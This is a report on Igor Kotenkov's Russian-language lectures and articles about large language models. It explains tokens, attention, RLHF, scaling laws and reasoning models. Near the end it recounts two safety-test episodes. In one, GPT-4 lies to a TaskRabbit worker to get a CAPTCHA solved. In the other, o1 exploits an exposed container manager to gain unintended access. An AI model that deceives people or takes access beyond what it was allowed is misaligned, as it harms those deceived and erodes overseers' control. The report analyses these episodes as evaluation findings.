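# Igor Kotenkov's Russian-language video lectures and talks on large language models

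## Igor Kotenkov, the videos and their audience

Igor Kotenkov explains large language models to Russian speakers. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Kotenkov writes the Telegram channel Сиолошная and appears on video in YouTube lectures, conference talks and streams. (Igor V. Kotenko, a computer security researcher in St Petersburg, is a different person.) YouTube publicly shows how many times a video has been played, but not how many people watched it or how many of them are programmers or newcomers.

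A newcomer needs only a few ideas to follow an explanation of large language models, and nearly all of them concern predicting the next piece of text. Lecturers at Russian universities and research institutes teach the same material, and their slides are a fair guide to the standard introduction in Russian.

### Predicting the next token

*Языковые модели на основе нейронных сетей* ("Neural-network language models"; Майоров [Vladimir Mayorov], 2025) starts by formally defining a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, which assigns a probability P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) to every possible sequence. The Russian for "there was a strong draught from the window" should get a far higher probability than the same four Russian words shuffled.

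Nobody can store a probability for every possible sentence, so a model works with a second quantity, the probability of the next word given the words before it. The two are equivalent, because the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A system that predicts the next word well can therefore score whole sentences, and it can also write them by adding one word at a time.

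Майоров uses the opening «Осенью часто идет …», which literally means "In autumn often goes …". A Russian speaker finishes it with "rain", but snow and trams also "go" (идёт) in Russian. To keep the arithmetic small, this example gives a model only five possible continuations, with invented probabilities.

| Continuation | Meaning | Probability | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| дождь | rain | 0.70 | 0.935 |
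| снег | snow | 0.15 | 0.043 |
| мокрый | wet | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| град | hail | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| трамвай | tram | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

The model outputs the whole column of probabilities, not a single word. A separate, much simpler step then picks a word from the column. It can always take the top entry or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case about one run in ten continues with "wet". The program appends the chosen word to the text and runs the model again on the longer string. After «Осенью часто идет мокрый», the probabilities are quite different, and снег might now have 0.90. The chance of drawing "wet snow" is then 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The loop stops when the program draws a special end marker, which has a probability at every step like any other item.

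The last column shows what happens when the operator lowers a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of rain rises from 70% to about 93%, and the tram's falls to almost zero. Random drawing is the main reason a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

Grammar is the easy part of predicting the next word. Тихомиров (2025), in *Большие языковые модели* (M. M. Tikhomirov, "Large language models"), compares "I ate a fried nail" with "I ate a fried steak". Both are grammatical in Russian, and a model can only tell which is more likely if it has some trace of what people eat. Another example is the sentence "The first person in space was ___". To put most of the probability on Gagarin, a model has to encode the fact in some form. This is a good short answer to the complaint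 that an LLM "only" predicts the next word, since doing well at this simple objective takes a good deal of knowledge about the world.

A likely continuation can be false, because a mistake repeated often enough in the training text becomes the probable continuation.

### Tokens

Real models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list that the developers settle before training. Тихомиров (2023), in *Большие языковые модели*, an earlier lecture under the same title, shows the Russian word Интеллект ("intellect") split into _Ин, телл and ект, where the underscore marks the start of a word. These pieces don't match the word's root and ending because the usual splitting programs build their lists from letter combinations that occur often in a body of text, without regard to morphology.

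Splitting words into tokens lets a list of limited size cover any word, including misspellings and names that nobody has written before. But a word split into three tokens takes three rounds of prediction, and a token list built mostly from English text tends to split Russian into more pieces than English. The same message therefore takes more computation in Russian and uses more of the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Each token also enters the network as a number from the list rather than as letters, which is one reason chatbots have made mistakes on spelling questions.

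### Parameters and training

The probabilities come from parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. To show how training can produce them, a small example uses «мама мыла раму» ("mama washed the frame"), a phrase from Russian first reading books, as the entire training text. Each character is a token, and the model can look back at only one character, so training consists of counting which character follows which. The letter м occurs four times, followed twice by а, once by ы and once by у. After м, the model therefore gives а a probability of 1/2, and ы and у 1/4 each. After а, it gives м and a space 1/2 each.

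Generating from these counts, starting with р, can produce «рама мыла маму», "the frame washed mama". Two of its three words, рама and маму, do not occur in the training text. Both are real Russian words in the right case, with a nominative ending for the subject and an accusative ending for the object. The model has no rule of declension, and it can also produce non-words such as «мамамамыла». A correct ending is therefore weak evidence that a model has a grammar, although some regularities of grammar do emerge from statistics on what follows what.

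Counting fails for longer contexts because most twenty-word sequences have never occurred before. A neural network avoids this problem by computing the probabilities from its parameters, so that similar contexts give similar predictions. Майоров illustrates the idea with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Most current LLMs use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017.

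Training adjusts such a network through small corrections. The program takes a real sentence, hides the next token and compares the model's prediction with it. Because the correct token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything by hand. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the sentence about autumn really ended in "rain", the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it had ended in "tram", the penalty would have been −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the penalty. In the "rain" case, the correction raises the score of дождь in proportion to 0.30, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, and lowers the other four scores in proportion to the probability each token received. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters settle into values that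 predict well.

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In a 2025 lecture, Тихомиров gives 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes of memory just to hold its parameters, far more than a home computer has. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes, or less if its owner stores each parameter at lower precision. This is why models of 7 to 13 billion parameters can run on personal computers, as Тихомиров notes in a 2023 lecture.

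### Training as opposed to use

Once training ends, the developers normally freeze the parameters. Dmitry Gubanov, in *Большие языковые модели* (Губанов, 2026), describes the use of a model as X → XY, where X is the prompt and XY is the same prompt with a continuation Y attached. In a chat, the program includes the earlier messages in X with each new question, so the chatbot can refer to something the user wrote earlier even though its parameters haven't changed. Because the parameters are frozen, a model without a search tool has no information about events after its training text ends, unless the user supplies it.

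As Губанов puts it, an LLM at base only predicts the next token. Developers first train it on a huge and mixed body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues documents well but is an awkward assistant. It may answer a question with a list of further questions, because questions often come in lists in the training text. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with suitable replies. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people prefer. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect what would come next in a document from the internet. Describing ChatGPT as autocomplete leaves out this change.

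## The early lectures on transformers, ChatGPT and GPT-4

A 2023 article on Habr, a Russian-language site for technical articles, traces language models from T9, the predictive text on push-button phones, to ChatGPT. Another from the same year covers what GPT-4 had learned and why that was "a little creepy". Kotenkov probably wrote both with Pavel Komarovsky. The explanations below follow the few research papers that anyone explaining these subjects in 2023 had to draw on. The small numerical examples were invented for this report.

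### The T9 comparison

T9 worked out which word a user was typing on a keypad with several letters to a key, rather than predicting the next word. On a Russian keypad, к and л share the 4 key, о is on 5 and т is on 6, so 4-5-6 could mean кот ("cat") or лот (an auction lot). The program found the words in its dictionary that fitted the keys and offered the most common one first. Russian speakers later began to call any phone feature that corrects or suggests words "T9", and the comparison with a language model fits only this looser sense.

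The comparison is sound in the looser sense. Stuff (2024), a technology site, counts a phone's predictive text as a language model. Someone who keeps tapping the middle suggestion is running a chatbot's loop by hand. With a simple keyboard model, the text soon drifts off topic because the model uses only the last few words.

The comparison is misleading if people take it to mean that a large model only strings together words that often occur side by side. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes an experiment that Kenneth Li of Harvard and colleagues presented in May 2023. They trained a small GPT-style network on millions of games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, and trained it only to predict the next move. The moves it predicted were almost always legal. Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller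 network to read the state of each square from the first one's internal numbers, and it did so with few errors. When they changed those numbers to represent a flipped piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

So training on next-move prediction alone can give a network a working model of what the text describes. But Othello is a small closed world with exact rules, and the result doesn't show that a chatbot has an equally good model of medicine or law.

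T9 also had a user who checked every suggestion before accepting it. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens without anyone checking each one, and if a word near the beginning is wrong, the rest of the text has to fit it. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback, which Stuff notes was a later addition, and a phone's dictionary has no equivalent of this training.

### How attention works

In a Russian sentence that begins "The keys that Anna left on her brother's table yesterday", the next verb has to be plural because of "keys", although the nearest nouns are singular. A model that uses only the last two or three words will often get this wrong. Attention is the step that lets a transformer use the distant word. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper about machine translation.

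Inside the network each token is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model multiplies this vector by three tables of trained parameters to get three new vectors. The query represents what information would be useful at this position, the key represents what the token offers to others, and the value is the information itself. (These are loose descriptions. Training sets the numbers, and they needn't correspond to anything a person could name.) The whole operation is:

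Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one token to a row. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model divides these scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

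An example is the sentence «кошка увидела себя» ("the cat saw itself"), with one token per word and d = 4. The model is processing себя ("itself"), whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| кошка (cat) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| увидела (saw) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
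| себя (itself) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The powers of e add up to 11.11, so the weight on "cat" is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The output for себя ("itself") is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (6.7, 2.4). The model adds this to its existing vector for "itself", and later layers can then use the fact that "itself" means the cat.

Without the division by √d, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Those weights would still be workable, but the keys here have only four numbers. GPT-3's keys have 128, and longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, and training's corrections to the scores would be close to zero.

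During training, a model that writes text could copy the next token if it had access to it, so GPT models block the attention scores between each token and the tokens after it. This means увидела can use information from кошка and from itself, but not from себя. Attention ignores word order unless the model adds position information to each token's vector. Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel with separate parameters, then passes each token through a small network. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

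Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation. A text of 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take, has about 4.2 million query-key pairs per head, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

One half of the 2017 transformer processed the source sentence, and the other generated the translation. OpenAI kept only the second half, called the decoder. GPT-1, released in 2018, has 12 decoder layers and about 117 million parameters, according to Тихомиров's *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* (2025). OpenAI first trained it to predict text from several thousand unpublished books, then trained a separate copy further for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of the 12 tasks it was tested on, but each new task still needed its own labelled examples and training run.

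In 2019, OpenAI used GPT-2 to test whether a larger model could do such tasks with no further training. The model had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and learned from some 8 million web pages. To get a summary, the researchers put an article in the prompt and added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short version of a long post. The summaries looked reasonable, but on the usual automatic measure they scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article. GPT-2 showed that a prompt could replace further training, though the results were often too poor to use.

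In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues scaled the same design to 175 billion parameters to make GPT-3. They gave the model a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case. A prompt might list кот → cat and дом → house, then end with снег →. The likely continuation is "snow". The parameters are frozen, so the model doesn't retain what it picks up from the examples once the prompt is gone.

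GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. Its arithmetic results are better evidence of how it worked.

| Addition with several examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Three-digit numbers | 80.4% |
| Four-digit numbers | 25.5% |
| Five-digit numbers | 9.3% |

GPT-3 had learned something between a lookup table and the method of addition taught in school. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, which is evidence against memorisation. Some of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which is more likely when a model is calculating than when it is recalling an answer. But its accuracy collapsed at four digits, which wouldn't have happened if it had fully learned the rule for addition.

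### RLHF and the InstructGPT result

GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so it was still an awkward assistant. OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three stages.

The supervised stage was instruction tuning, with about 13,000 prompts and good replies that the contractors wrote.

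Next came a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. For each pair the reward model has to give the preferred reply a higher score than the other, and its penalty is:

−ln σ(score of preferred reply − score of other reply)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred reply scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the gap of 1.5 becomes a probability of 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 1.70. People find it easier to rank replies than to mark them out of ten, since two contractors can agree on which reply is better even if they use the scale differently.

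In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Left alone, the language model would drift towards any odd wording that the reward model happened to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

adjusted reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the reply / old probability)

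Suppose β is 0.1. A strange reply scores 2.0, but the new model is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as the supervised model was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69, which reduces the score to 1.31. An ordinary reply that scores 1.5 and is as likely as before has no penalty, so it ends up with the higher score.

Contractors preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included good examples, so careful prompting could make up less than half of the difference.

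People preferred the small model's answers on the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, but this doesn't mean that the small model knew more. Some scores on standard language tests fell after RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix pretraining text back in to limit the drop. The preferences also came from a small group who agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Roughly 96% of the training prompts were in English, so ChatGPT learned how to respond to Russian users almost entirely from English examples.

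Instruction tuning takes under 0.1% of the computation used for pretraining, according to Тихомиров (2025) in *Большие языковые модели Ruadapt*. For their largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report about 0.13% for the supervised stage and 1.6% for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used nearly the same method with conversations added to the data. Much of what seemed new to the public that winter came from this small final part of the training and from the free chat window.

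### GPT-4 at its release

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* describes a model that wrote more naturally and solved problems more accurately than its predecessor and could take images as input, but still showed bias and "hallucinated" (made things up). The public could not yet use the image input.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave detailed test results but withheld the model's size, design, training data and computation. Any parameter count in a lecture of that year was therefore a leak or a guess. The most quoted result was from a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, on which OpenAI put GPT-4 around the top 10% of candidates and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez later showed that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Against first-time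 candidates, he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile, which was still a large jump from GPT-3.5.

Russian speakers had a better reason to notice GPT-4, which scored higher in Russian than GPT-3.5 had in English. On a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, which OpenAI machine-translated into 26 languages, the scores were about 83% and 70%.

The report also describes an episode that fits the words "a little creepy". Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one trial, it needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then told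 the worker that it had a vision impairment.

The model did lie, and nobody had scripted the lie, but the testers had given it its goal and a researcher carried out its actions on the web. In the same tests, an early version of GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. In 2023 the episode was good evidence that a model trained to be helpful could deceive a stranger when this served its task, but it did little to show that the model could accomplish much without help.

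## The later talks on scaling laws and reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released two early versions of o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An article written within weeks of the release argued that o1 began a new paradigm in AI. The English machine translation on prog.world, *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*, names no author but ends with an invitation to "my TG channel Sioloshnaya", so Kotenkov almost certainly wrote the article. Searches found no transcript or review of Kotenkov's talks and streams from 2024 on, so what he said in them about risk, governance and the arrival of human-level AI, and how audiences reacted, remains unknown.

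The old paradigm was to train larger models on more text. Developers had good reason to expect that to work, because of scaling laws.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. This error, usually called the loss, is the average training penalty per token on text that the model hasn't seen.

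In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, across a wide range of model sizes. A company could therefore train a few small models to predict the loss of one that would cost millions of dollars.

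Kaplan and colleagues also advised that when computation increases tenfold, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and the training text only 1.9 times as long. GPT-3 fits this advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was far too little text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

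L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. For example, both "rain" and "snow" can follow "In autumn often goes". The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, where A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the loss added by having limited data, where B sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

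The computation budget C is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Since C is fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. DeepMind had already built Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size.

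| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cost of limited size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cost of limited data (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The 6ND rule slightly undercounts Gopher's training computation; DeepMind's fuller count is 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its additional data lowered it by 0.09. The net drop of 0.06 means that Chinchilla gives the correct token about 6% more probability on average. On the broad multiple-choice test that OpenAI later used for GPT-4, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also uses a quarter as much computation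 to generate each token.

"About 20 tokens per parameter" became a rule of thumb, but the published constants don't give that ratio. Minimising the formula for Chinchilla's compute budget gives a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts and found that the fit was inaccurate. Their corrected constants are consistent with about 20 tokens per parameter. The mistake would have made little practical difference, since even by the published formula the 32-billion-parameter model and Chinchilla differ in loss by less than 0.01.

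The rule also covers only the cost of training. A company that expects millions of users saves money by training a small model for much longer than the rule calls for. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and the model runs on a good home computer.

A scaling law can't predict which skills a model will have at a given loss. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but failed on five-digit ones, and the formula doesn't predict that limit. Its constants also apply only to a particular combination of network design, text mixture and training method. A better combination reaches a lower loss with the same amount of computation.

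Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, returned to this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. That ceiling is about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, but the Chinchilla formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, predicts that the extra computation reduces the loss only from 1.94 to 1.80. That reduction alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a 2022 model that got a third of its multiple-choice questions wrong and systems that prove new theorems. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The scaling laws are still useful for planning a training run, but they describe much less of the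 progress than they seemed to in 2020, partly because they leave out reasoning training.

### Written-out working

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer "What is 17 × 24?" immediately, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through its layers. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, each step is easy, and the model can use both results through attention when it writes 408.

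In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, a few solved school maths problems in the prompt. With the same parameters, PaLM solved 17.9% of new problems when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they also contained the working.

At that stage, models wrote out their working because the prompt led them to. In the university lecture *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Olev dates the change to 2024, when developers began to train the behaviour into the model. This matters because textbooks rarely print the approaches that the writer tried and dropped, so a model that only imitates worked examples gets little practice in noticing that it has gone wrong.

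### Test-time compute

Writing out longer working before an answer takes more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations for a 200-token reply and about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, roughly 50 times as many, if it first writes 10,000 tokens of working.

The simplest way to spend extra computation needs no new training. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and it makes five independent tries. The majority is right if at least three tries are right:

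- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so five times the computation raises the success rate from 60% to about 68%. Twenty-five tries would raise it to about 85%. But voting lowers the success rate when the model is usually wrong. At 40% per try, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting also changes nothing if "60%" means that the model always gets six questions in ten right and always gets the other four wrong.

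Independent attempts at a problem can't build on each other, but a model trained to reason writes one long text in which it can use an earlier result, check it, or abandon an approach that isn't working. El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, three of the researchers behind o1, described this in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) as breaking a problem into sub-steps and correcting errors, and said that o1 learned it through reinforcement learning.

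OpenAI's own results allow a rough comparison of the two methods on AIME, a hard American school math competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 problems in a single try. o1 solved 74% in a single try and 83% by majority vote over 64 tries. Training and longer reasoning therefore added 62 percentage points, and majority voting added another nine.

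Two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1 show its AIME accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent answering. These are new scaling laws in a loose sense. The computation axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the last.

### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

OpenAI did not publish its training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed account of a comparable result, in *DeepSeek-R1*.

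DeepSeek started with a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained and that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The researchers gave it maths and programming problems and asked it to show its working before giving the answer. A simple program checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the code against tests. The model got a reward for a correct result and a small one for keeping to the format. Nobody wrote example solutions for it or graded its working.

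At this stage DeepSeek did not use a reward model, as RLHF does, because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Whether a whole-number answer is correct does not depend on how well the language model argues for it.

The training method, GRPO, compares several tries at the same problem. Each try's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards vary). If the model makes four tries and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct try scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the correct try more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four tries fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, so the method only works on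 problems the model can already solve sometimes.

This first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, and to 86.7% by majority vote over 64 tries. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although length wasn't part of the reward. Longer answers were right more often, so training reinforced them. R1-Zero also began to pause partway through a solution and recheck its steps.

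R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable worked examples. It also added a reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered accuracy. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about level with the full version of o1, which scored 79.2%. DeepSeek tuned R1 for Chinese and English, and warned that it might reason in English when asked a question in another language, such as Russian.

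It isn't clear how much of this was new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave smaller models hundreds of tries at each problem. The reasoning-trained versions were clearly better with one try, but the base versions solved more of the problems at least once when given hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That is still most of what matters to someone who needs one correct answer, and the result doesn't rule out that longer training on harder problems adds new abilities.

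### Was o1 a new paradigm?

Kotenkov's argument, as translated by prog.world, is largely about the supply of training data. Each new GPT was larger than the last and trained for longer, and there might not be enough text for the next one. A reasoning model could produce the missing text. Kotenkov expected o1 or its successor to generate a significant share of the training data for future models, which would in turn generate better data. He described this as a flywheel, and o1 as only a first attempt at starting it.

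Kotenkov adds that researchers critical of the models publish a task that models fail, conclude that models can't plan, and see a new model solve it three to five months later. His example is a problem from the opening remarks at ACL, a major conference on language technology. The unreleased full version of o1 solved the problem almost every time.

Romero (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, also wrote that a new paradigm was being born, and predicted that OpenAI would put most of its resources into it. But the day after o1's release, Saplin called it an incremental update in *OpenAI o1 Release is so Reminiscent of Apple Events*. The charts of o1 beating people in exams reminded Saplin of the charts for GPT-4 eighteen months earlier. The Czech weekly Technický týdeník wrote that o1 was not a fundamental leap to a new generation but had some promising methods. GZERO Media (2024) asked whether "reasoning"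 was a marketing term for more sophisticated pattern-matching.

Saplin's judgement of the product was fair. As Kotenkov points out, the versions available in September 2024 didn't accept files or images and couldn't run code. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for personal writing. Romero replied in a later post on The Algorithmic Bridge, *OpenAI o1: 10 Implications For the Future*, that o1 was the most primitive version of a new kind of AI and that nobody should judge the kind by it. His argument was reasonable but impossible to check in 2024.

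That same month, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues ran a better test of the pattern-matching question in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. On a block-stacking puzzle, the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the cases and o1-preview solved 97.8%. They then replaced the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. Ordinary models fell to under 5%, while o1-preview still solved 52.8%, so it seems to have done more than match familiar wording, but without fully following the logic. With the original wording, o1-preview solved only about 24% of the cases that needed plans of 20 steps or more.

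The clearest evidence for reasoning training came from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big attempt to improve its models through scaling without it. Kotenkov had passed on a rumour that the model, known as "Orion", would arrive as GPT-5 by the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the headline of *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) described it as already lagging behind competitors. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model yet. It scored 36.7% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o in the same comparison, so scaling still improved results. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%.

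GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, by which time reasoning was a standard part of ChatGPT. It put ordinary and reasoning models behind a single product, so the separate family of reasoning models that Kotenkov described had lasted less than a year. TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) describes a divided response to the release, with some people concluding that progress was real but might no longer be exponential.

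Results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, make it hard to defend the view that progress was slowing down. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Reasoning training doesn't explain the whole gain, because the underlying models also improved over that period. Still, the objection that o1 was an incremental update now looks weak. This kind of training should work best on maths with checkable answers, so the scores are weaker evidence about essays or legal advice.

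Kotenkov's flywheel claim, that the output of one generation helps to produce a smarter next generation, has been partly confirmed. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning models. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME this way, compared with 47.0% when the same model was trained directly with reinforcement learning. This shows that a strong model's output is excellent training data for a weaker one, but not that it can produce a smarter one. R1 itself is a modest example of that, since DeepSeek built part of its training data from earlier versions of the model and filtered it by checking the answers. Without this check, the next model would also learn the previous one's mistakes. Kotenkov was also right that open models would follow o1. R1, which anyone can download, appeared about four months after the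 previews.

### The hacking test

The article's remarks on risk centre on one of OpenAI's safety tests. The testers asked o1 to break into a program running in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and read a secret line of text from a file. When the container failed to start, o1 scanned the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open the program that manages all the containers. It used this program to list the containers and tried to repair the broken one. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container, with the start command changed to print the secret file.

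Kotenkov treats this as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. The model had a goal, and when the intended route was closed, it gained more access than anyone meant it to have. This is a fair small-scale example. But the task was hacking, and a good contestant finds unexpected ways in, so the episode is better evidence of the model's persistence and the testers' mistake than of any wish for power.

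Kotenkov concluded that language models were not yet sophisticated enough to plot against people, break something on purpose and then lie about it, but that developers did not fully control them. The first claim was already doubtful, since GPT-4 had lied to a TaskRabbit worker before its release.

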